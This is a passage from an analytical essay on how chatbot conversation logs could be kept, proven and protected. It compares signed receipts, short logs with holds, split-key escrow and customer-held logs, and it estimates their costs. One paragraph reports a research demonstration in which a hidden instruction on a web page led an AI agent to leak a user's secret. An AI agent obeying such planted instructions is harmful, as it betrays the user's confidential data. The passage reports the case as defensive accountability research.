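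One good objection to the post was that a thief could timestamp the emails before Google published the key, which would show that the signatures dated from when only Google could make them. Green accepted this but thought it mattered less than the years of old mail that a thief finds in one break-in. A commenter who said he had helped create DKIM called the lasting proof "a nice accident", useful when an employee denies having sent something. He also doubted that the thieves in the Podesta case had heard of DKIM. Green's claim about incentives is plausible but unproven, because he had no figures showing that signatures lead to more thefts.

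Chats are probably a worse case than email, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't write to anyone they know. Green doesn't object to people who choose to sign their messages, though, so on his principle a provider could offer receipts to users who ask for them. But the woman had no reason to ask for one on 3 March.

One compromise is a receipt that expires. In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green designed email signatures that anyone can forge after a delay. A chatbot provider could set the delay to three years, so that a receipt would be usable as evidence in most lawsuits but not afterwards. The provider would then have to give up publishing timestamped hashes of all exchanges, which keep old receipts credible if someone steals the signing key. The hashes would also keep them credible if the provider published the key on purpose to make them expire.

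### How much does deniability protect people?

Deniability seems to protect users very little in court. Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan (2025), in *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, examined 140 Swiss cases with evidence from WhatsApp, which uses the same core protocol as Signal. Only two cases included a challenge to the messages' authenticity, the judges accepted the messages in both, and no case mentioned deniability. They also cite a review of 228 US cases in which nobody raised deniability either.

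In another study that Collins and colleagues describe, mock jurors saw a screenshot of a Signal chat in which a politician seemed to take a bribe. When the defence only said the screenshot was fake, 71 percent voted guilty. When experts explained that the messages were deniable, or the jurors learned of a tool for editing chats, no more than 26 percent did. So the argument that a chat could have been faked can work, but a US judge may not let jurors hear it if nothing connects the editing tool to the messages in the case.

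Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, think the courts are right. Courts have always admitted testimony and letters, even though witnesses can lie and people can forge letters, and then looked at the surrounding evidence. They argue that a message's credibility depends on how good a fake has to be, how easy it is to make one, and how long the system keeps messages by default. On that view, a user worried about her chats would do better to delete them than to rely on cryptography.

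For trials, this weakens the objection to receipts, since a court would probably believe an unsigned copy anyway. The objection still largely holds for newspapers and blackmailers, who often can't explain where a document came from. News organisations checked the signatures on leaked emails because they didn't trust the people who supplied them.

Receipts would also let other people demand verifiable copies of a user's conversations. An employer who orders staff to hand over their chatbot histories currently can't tell whether anything has been edited. If exports were signed, the employer could insist on signed copies and treat a refusal as suspicious. A border guard or a controlling husband could do the same. The husband may believe what he reads without a signature, but he might want one to show a judge in a custody dispute.

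Most users seem to prefer proof. In a survey that Collins and colleagues summarise, about 60 percent wanted only messages that nobody could later deny, and 12.7 percent wanted only deniable ones. Only 0.6 percent correctly understood a definition of deniability, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

### Proofs that only one party can check

Message franking suggests a way to keep most of the benefit of user-held proof while avoiding much of the danger. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation in encrypted services, notes that franking removes deniability only towards the moderator. Outsiders without the moderator's key can't verify a message.

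An independent ombudsman could hold the key for a chatbot's authentication codes and share it with the provider. The woman could then take her text and code to the ombudsman in June, and the provider couldn't block the check. A thief who stole the same file couldn't prove anything to a newspaper, because the newspaper wouldn't have the key. If the ombudsman and the provider used a new key each month and destroyed it after three years, the codes would expire too.

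The ombudsman would have to refuse anyone who could neither show that the account was theirs nor produce a court order. A government could still force the ombudsman to check a dissident's chats, so the safety of this arrangement depends on the country that hosts it. A court would also have to trust the ombudsman's result, since anyone with the key could have made the code. *KeyForge* cites research showing that a party with trusted hardware can get around deniability in many systems, because the hardware can attest to outsiders what it received.

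For incident claims, this still looks better than a signature that anyone can check, because the woman needs to convince only a court and perhaps an insurer. A journalist who wanted to publish her story would have to ask the ombudsman to confirm it, and would lose some independence as a result.

### People who cannot keep proof

All these methods depend on the user thinking about evidence while chatting. A 14-year-old in a role-play with a companion chatbot won't request a signed copy. Someone thinking about suicide may delete the conversation so that nobody finds it. An app could save proof automatically, but the proof would then be on a phone that a violent parent or partner might search.

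Giving parents copies would create a similar problem. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, don't let parents read a linked teenager's chats, though OpenAI may alert them to signs of serious danger. That seems right, because some teenagers need to ask the chatbot about their parents. A sealed copy that could be opened only with a court's permission would be safer than a parent's login, but someone would have to hold it.

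When a user dies, her family may need both her chats and proof of them. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl had inherited her Facebook account and could read her messages. They wanted to know whether her death was suicide. In most US states, an executor can generally read private messages only if the dead person agreed beforehand, for example in a will. It isn't clear that these laws treat a chat with an AI as a private message. If they do, they work poorly for teenagers, who usually can't make a will.

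Apple and Google let users name someone who can get their data after they die. A chatbot provider could offer the same choice and include the receipts. Otherwise the family might recover the text from a phone but be unable to prove it is authentic, because the codes they need are locked behind a password nobody knows.

User-held proof helps least when people are harmed by someone else's chats. The woman Darren Zhou stalked had no access to his ChatGPT account, and he had no reason to save evidence for her. In the Soelberg case, only the killer could have exported the chats, and he had also died. These claimants depend on the provider's log and a court order to obtain it, so they would have no chat evidence if the provider relied on users to keep it.

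### When the provider cannot read the chats

Some services are built so that the provider can't produce a readable log for anyone, though it may know that an account was active on 3 March. Proton's chatbot Lumo, launched in July 2025, encrypts saved chats with keys that Proton doesn't hold. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, also runs the model inside protected hardware, so that even the company's staff can't see the questions.

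If the woman had used such a service, deleting the chat on 10 March would have immediately left no readable copy, and there would have been no 30-day period in which a complaint could save it. If she had kept the chat, her copy would have been the only one a court could read. A dishonest user could edit such a copy without fear that the provider would produce the original.

Protected hardware offers a partial solution. It can already prove to the user's device which software it is running, and it could use the same ability to sign each answer before deleting it. The user would keep a signed copy, and the provider would never see the text. If she lost that copy, or died without leaving anyone the password to her phone, no legal order against the provider could recover what the chatbot told her.

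## How would different logging schemes handle the same dispute?

Providers could combine short retention, holds, receipts and encryption in many ways. Five combinations cover most of what companies do now or researchers have proposed. They differ mainly in what happens to a chat once its user deletes it:

1. Long archive: the provider keeps the full text of every chat for three years, whatever the user deletes.
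2. Short log with a hold: the provider erases a deleted chat after 30 days, unless somebody reports an incident before then and the provider freezes it.
3. User-held receipts: the provider erases the text as soon as it has answered. The user's device keeps the text and a signed receipt, and the provider keeps only a salted commitment, for three years.
4. Split-key log: the provider encrypts each chat, divides the key among the user, an independent custodian and a reserve holder, and destroys its own copy. Any two of the three can open the chat. The encrypted text lasts three years, even if the user deletes the chat from her account.
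5. Customer-held log: a business runs its chatbot on a provider's model with zero data retention (ZDR). The provider stores no text, and the business keeps its own log for three years.

Three years covers the usual time limit for an injury claim in California, New York or England.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, come closest to recommending the short log with a hold. They want developers to store complete logs for a default period and to extend that period if an investigation needs more time. They would also allow longer storage for AI agents that do riskier work, such as helping users with financial decisions. They accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention (ZDR).

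### The medicine case under each scheme

Suppose the chatbot did tell the woman to take twelve tablets. With a long archive, the provider can find the chat on 20 June from her account and the date. The court sees the whole conversation, including any correction that followed.

With the short log, she is 72 days too late to freeze the chat. The result depends on whether someone asks her about chatbots soon enough. If she had gone to hospital on 25 March and a nurse had suggested freezing it, she would have had 15 days to spare.

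User-held receipts would help her only if she still had them after deleting the chat, and somebody who deletes a chat about her health probably wants it off her phone too. The delete button's default setting could matter more here than the cryptography, because she could still prove the wording if the app had moved the text and receipt to a locked folder, but would have no proof if it had erased both.

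The split-key log works even if she didn't anticipate a dispute. She and the custodian combine their shares of the key, and the court reads the chat. If she has lost her share, the custodian and the reserve holder can open the log for her.

A customer-held log exists only if the patient used a business's chatbot, such as a pharmacy's. The pharmacy has the full conversation, but it is also the company she is suing. *Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests a remedy for records that a business keeps about itself. When an AI agent calls an outside service, that service signs a record of the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log. The AI provider could do the same for the pharmacy's chatbot, signing each answer and encrypting the record for the patient. The pharmacy couldn't edit an answer without contradicting the signed record. But the provider would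 need a reliable way to get the patient's key, or the pharmacy could substitute one it controlled.

### If the user or the provider lies

Suppose the chatbot said two tablets and the woman changed it to twelve. The long archive and the split-key log would both reveal the forgery. The short log would reveal it only until 9 April, and because providers publish their deletion schedules, a forger could wait until 10 April to complain.

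With user-held receipts, her altered text wouldn't match any commitment, so she would have to claim that she had lost the receipt. Many honest people will actually lose theirs, and a court would have no good way to tell her apart from them.

If the provider lies instead, the long archive gives little protection. The provider can edit the chat, or claim that a fault destroyed it, unless it published commitments at the time. User-held receipts protect best against this. The split-key log is nearly as good, because the provider can't read the sealed chats and so can't tell which ones to alter. The provider could still delete them all, or seal a false version when the chat takes place, so the custodian should keep a hash of each encrypted chat and the user's device should check the text before the provider seals it.

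With the short log, the provider could tamper with a chat before or after freezing it. It should sign a hash of the frozen chat and give it to the user, which would at least rule out later changes.

### If the user has died, or the victim never used the chatbot

When a user dies, the family may be unable to use receipts on a locked phone. A long archive still works, and so does the split-key log, because the custodian and the reserve holder can open it under a court order. The short log works if the user hadn't deleted the chat, or if somebody acts within 30 days. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, warns that some online platforms delete the data of inactive accounts, so even saved data can be lost.

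People harmed through someone else's chats need a log that the user doesn't control, and courts have recently been willing to grant them access to such logs. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. Four days later, a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by the end of that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

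On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, went further in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and ordered that the attacker's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted the logs sealed, arguing in part that the Stored Communications Act protected them. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding leaves open whether it does, but weakens one of the few federal protections that chatbot users might have claimed.

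If OpenAI had used user-held receipts, it would have had no text to hand over in either case. The attacker also opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first, so even an immediate hold on the banned account would have missed everything she wrote on the second.

### If the harm appears after two years

Suppose the tablets slowly damaged the woman's kidneys, and a doctor discovers this two years after the chat. The provider would have erased the short log about 23 months earlier. Her receipt would help if she still had it after two years and perhaps a change of phone. The long archive, the split-key log and the pharmacy's log would all still exist, but only for another year. In England, the three years she has to sue can start when she learns of the injury, so she could still sue after all three records were gone.

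A hold could help with slow injuries only if she had used it when she deleted the chat, and she had no reason to.

### What each scheme proves and exposes

The table covers deleted chats, since providers already store most of the others.

| Scheme | What it can prove | Breach | Subpoena or court order | Bankruptcy | Insider misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long archive | Wording, order and context for three years, if people trust the provider | Three years of everybody's chats | Any chat from those years | The whole archive could be for sale | Staff could read any chat unless strict controls stop them |
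| Short log with a hold | The same, but only for chats that somebody reports within 30 days | 30 days of chats, plus frozen ones | Recent and frozen chats | A much smaller archive | Staff could read recent and frozen chats |
| User-held receipts | Wording and time, even against the provider, if the user kept the file | Hashes from the provider, or provable chats from a stolen phone | Times of use from the provider, text from the user | Hashes | Very little after the answer |
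| Split-key log | Wording, order and context for three years | Unreadable text, unless thieves also get two shares | Any chat, if the court can compel two holders | Unreadable text that somebody must keep storing | Two holders would have to collude |
| Customer-held log | Whatever the business recorded, if people trust it | One business's chats, perhaps with weak security | Any chat the business kept | One business's log could be for sale | The business's staff could read or edit chats |

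Removing names from a long archive would reduce these risks less than it seems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or combined.

Under all five schemes, a dishonest provider could also secretly keep a copy of the text, unless it ran the model inside protected hardware as Confer does.

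### The UK's hold for children's data

Britain has the best working example of an incident hold. Since 30 September 2025, when a coroner gives Ofcom certain information about a child's death, Ofcom has had to order the relevant online services to preserve the child's data (Ofcom's *Statement* (2025)). Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices* lists the data as content, metadata, searches, friend lists and the channels the child followed. The hold lasts a year and can be extended by six months. According to the barristers' chambers Outer Temple, deliberately deleting or altering the data is a crime, and senior managers may be liable.

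In the first eight months, coroners made 119 preservation requests, and the services complied with all of them, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Coroners asked the services for information only seven times in that period. More of these requests may follow as inquests proceed, but the figures show that a hold can preserve far more data than anyone reads.

Campaigners and bereaved parents wanted the holds to be automatic. The government objected in January 2026 that this would cover all deaths of children over five (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). By March it had agreed in principle but wanted to exclude some deaths, and a second debate that month was partly about which ones.

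Under section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a coroner in England or Wales must notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17. Notification is not required if the coroner has no duty to investigate the death or is satisfied that the child's online data is irrelevant to it. This trigger is wider, but the coroner's hold lasts six months instead of a year. Only a small part of the section had come into force by the end of June.

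Five working days is fast enough for a 30-day log. If a child deleted a chat on the day he died, the provider would normally still have it for about three weeks after the coroner's notification. But these holds depend on the Online Safety Act, and the law firm Wiggin reports concern that some AI chatbots fall outside it. The 2026 act lets ministers make regulations on harms from AI, which might close the gap.

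### An incident hold for chatbots

A hold for chatbots should also cover adults and people who survive. It could have three routes, with more evidence required as the request moves further from the user's own data:

| Who asks | Evidence | What the provider freezes | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account holder | Her login | The chats she selects | Two years |
| A coroner, or a dead user's family | A coroner's notice, or a death certificate and proof of kinship | The whole account | One year, with one extension of six months |
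| Somebody harmed by another person's use | A police report, threatening message or draft lawsuit that connects the account to the harm | Chats from stated dates | 90 days, or longer if a court agrees |

If somebody sues within these periods, the hold should continue until the case ends.

The account holder shouldn't have to show she was harmed, because at first she may only suspect the chatbot. Since she can't open a deleted chat, the app should show her a list of recent deletions with dates and short titles. The provider would erase the list along with the chats.

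The provider should freeze every branch of the conversation, including answers the user discarded, along with the surrounding data that investigators need, such as the system prompt and tool calls. After a death, it makes sense to freeze the whole account because nobody may know which chats matter. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it would also have made sense to look for the attacker's other accounts, but only after an independent person had approved the search, since linking accounts can identify people who wanted to stay anonymous.

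Nobody at the provider should be able to read a frozen chat by default. The user could download her own frozen chat. Her opponent in a lawsuit would need her consent or a court order to read it, and the provider's lawyers could read it only for that dispute.

The system built in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) could enforce part of this. It runs the model and stores the encryption keys inside protected hardware. Before any user data leaves, the system must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect.

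In the demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction, and the agent obeyed it by sending the secret to an outside address. The user found the leak in the log and asked for an investigation. A second AI agent then read the saved messages inside the protected hardware and reported the cause to the provider without revealing the secret.

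Recording the disclosures made tasks take only 0.44 percent longer. But users have to check the log, and Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider won't hide secrets in coded text. An AI's summary also wouldn't satisfy a court that needed to know whether the chatbot had written "two" or "twelve".

### Notice and mass requests

An account holder who freezes a chat should immediately get a signed confirmation with the hash, the date and the day the hold ends. If someone else asks for the hold, the provider should tell the account holder within a week and let him take any objection to an independent reviewer. A court could delay the notice if notifying him might endanger a victim. In the stalking case, telling the ex-boyfriend that his former partner had asked for his chats could have provoked him.

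The notice also discourages people from using holds to harass each other. A jealous husband could claim that his wife's chats had harmed him, but he would have to sign a statement with legal penalties for lying, he would learn nothing from the hold, and she would receive notice of it.

Mass requests are a bigger danger because they could cause logs meant to be kept briefly to be kept for a long time. The provider should require each outside request to name one account and one incident, and refuse requests based on keywords or types of user. Anyone who needs more, as the New York Times did, should have to persuade a judge.

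The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objected strongly when the judge in that case ordered OpenAI to keep everybody's deleted chats. It argued that the order disregarded millions of users' privacy without a reasonable basis for thinking it would produce evidence. EFF accepted that suitably narrow preservation orders are common in lawsuits, so its objection wouldn't rule out a hold on one chat. In a separate article about police access, EFF says that AI companies should insist on warrants, resist unlawful bulk requests and tell users how many government requests they receive. A provider should also publish the number of holds.

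Users could cause a similar problem by installing software that freezes every chat automatically. A limit of perhaps 20 frozen chats per account would prevent that and affect few people with a real complaint.

### How a two-of-three key works

The split-key log uses a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method hides the key in a straight line. Any two points determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

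Suppose the key *K* is 42. The user's device picks a random slope *a*, say 31, and calculates a share for each holder *x*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97:

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a* · *x* (mod 97)

The user gets *f*(1) = 73, the custodian gets *f*(2) = 7, and the reserve holder gets *f*(3) = 38. If the user and the custodian cooperate, they find the slope by subtracting her share from the custodian's, which gives 7 − 73 = −66, or 31 after adding 97. They then subtract the slope from her share to get 73 − 31 = 42. The custodian and the reserve holder can recover 42 without her. They calculate the slope as 38 − 7 = 31, then 7 − 2 × 31 = −55, which is 42 after adding 97.

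The custodian, acting alone, learns nothing about the key from the number 7, because for every possible key there is a slope that produces 7. A real key would be far too long to guess.

The provider shouldn't be the reserve holder, because it and the custodian could then open any chat without the user. A court registry or a second custodian in another country would be safer. Two institutions could still open a chat against the user's wishes. Families and third-party victims need that power, but a government could abuse it.

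### What has happened when people held keys for others

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to void its online election because one of its three trustees lost his part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result (Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Turner, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports that the association switched to a system that needs only two of the three trustees and gave them clearer written procedures. Ordinary chatbot users have less practice at protecting keys than professional cryptographers, so some of them will lose theirs too.

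A single custodian has the opposite weakness, since anyone with legal power over it can force it to grant access. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft handed over recovery keys for three encrypted laptops in response to a search warrant. The owners' encryption gave them no protection against the valid warrant, even though nothing had failed technically.

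The best-known government scheme failed for political and technical reasons. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the escrow. The chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the data that identified its key, so a computer could try random values until a false one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Few people outside the government bought the chip, and the plan collapsed within a few years.

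China has built a newer system that splits identity information between two agencies. Its designers scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is, while the State Information Center knows which AI agent belongs to which coded identity. Businesses that deal with the agent learn neither. An investigator who wants to identify the agent's owner has to compel both agencies to disclose what they know.

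He and his colleagues concede that a state able to compel both holders can defeat the split. They argue that the two requests at least leave a record in two places, but that deters abuse only if someone independent can see the record. They add that mathematical key-splitting has the same weakness if all the holders are in one country. This is a good reason to put the reserve holder for a chat log abroad, though a foreign holder would also slow legitimate court orders.

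*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) makes the broader objection that even if people agree on a good reason for access to encrypted data, others could use the same access to track and target users on a large scale without being noticed. A split-key log of a billion people's chats would be a very attractive target. Giving each chat its own key limits the damage from one improper opening, but it doesn't stop a government from demanding thousands of keys.

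Researchers have designed some of the parts a custodian would need. *TRUST* (2026) encrypts each step in a record of an AI's reasoning separately, so that no auditor can read all of it, and uses shared keys to prevent a minority of holders from colluding. *EigenAI* (2026) marks each receipt with the period of its encryption key and does not rebuild keys from retired periods. A chat custodian could use the same rule to make logs unreadable after three years.

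Neither design creates an independent custodian for consumers' chats, and nobody seems to have published a complete plan for one. OpenAI is developing a related system for businesses, in which OpenAI stores the encrypted text and the customer controls the keys. This protects the customer's text from OpenAI's staff. But a pharmacy that wanted to hide a bad answer could refuse to provide the key or claim to have lost it, and no one else would have a copy.

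### What would the schemes cost?

*The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs* (2026), a conference listing from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, says that more than a billion people use chatbots each week. The storage estimates here assume that one provider serves a billion people, each having three exchanges a day, and that each exchange takes up 10 KB, of which 2 KB is the text and the rest is context such as retrieved documents. They also assume that users delete everything immediately, which makes them upper estimates, and that storage costs $20 per terabyte (TB) per month, roughly the price of ordinary cloud storage.

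| Scheme | Data in storage at any time | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long archive | 33,000 TB of text and context | $7.9 million |
| Short log with a hold | 900 TB, plus about 0.2 TB of frozen chats | $216,000 |
| User-held receipts | 210 TB of commitments and times | $50,000 |
| Split-key log | 33,000 TB of encrypted text and context | $7.9 million |
| Customer-held log | 0.055 TB for a pharmacy with 1,000 chats a day | $13 for that pharmacy |

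The estimate for frozen chats is based on five exchanges per chat and two-year holds on one chat in 100,000. With user-held receipts, each person's device would also have to store about 12 MB a year, about as much as a few photos.

So even the long archive would cost less than a cent per user per year to store. The risk of a breach is the bigger cost. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a breach exposing every user, and the breach cost the provider only $10 per user, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, over twelve times the storage bill. The true probability and cost of a breach are unknown, but they would have to be much lower for storage to be the main expense.

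Staff would cost more than storage under the short log too. Holding one chat in 100,000 would mean about 2.2 million holds a year. If an employee spent half an hour on each, at $60 an hour, the provider would pay about $66 million. If software accepted the 99 percent that came from account holders and employees handled only the rest, the provider would pay less than $1 million. This is another reason to ask account holders for only a login.

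The split-key log would need a custodian with its own staff. In Ofcom's figures on child deaths, the number of information requests is about 6 percent of the number of preservation requests. If the same share of disputed chats had to be opened, the custodian would open roughly 130,000 a year. At two hours each, the work would cost about $15 million, on top of storage. Child deaths are a poor guide to ordinary complaints, so the real number could be very different. But even at several times that cost, the scheme would cost less than 10 cents per user per year. The harder problem would be finding a custodian that both users and courts trust.
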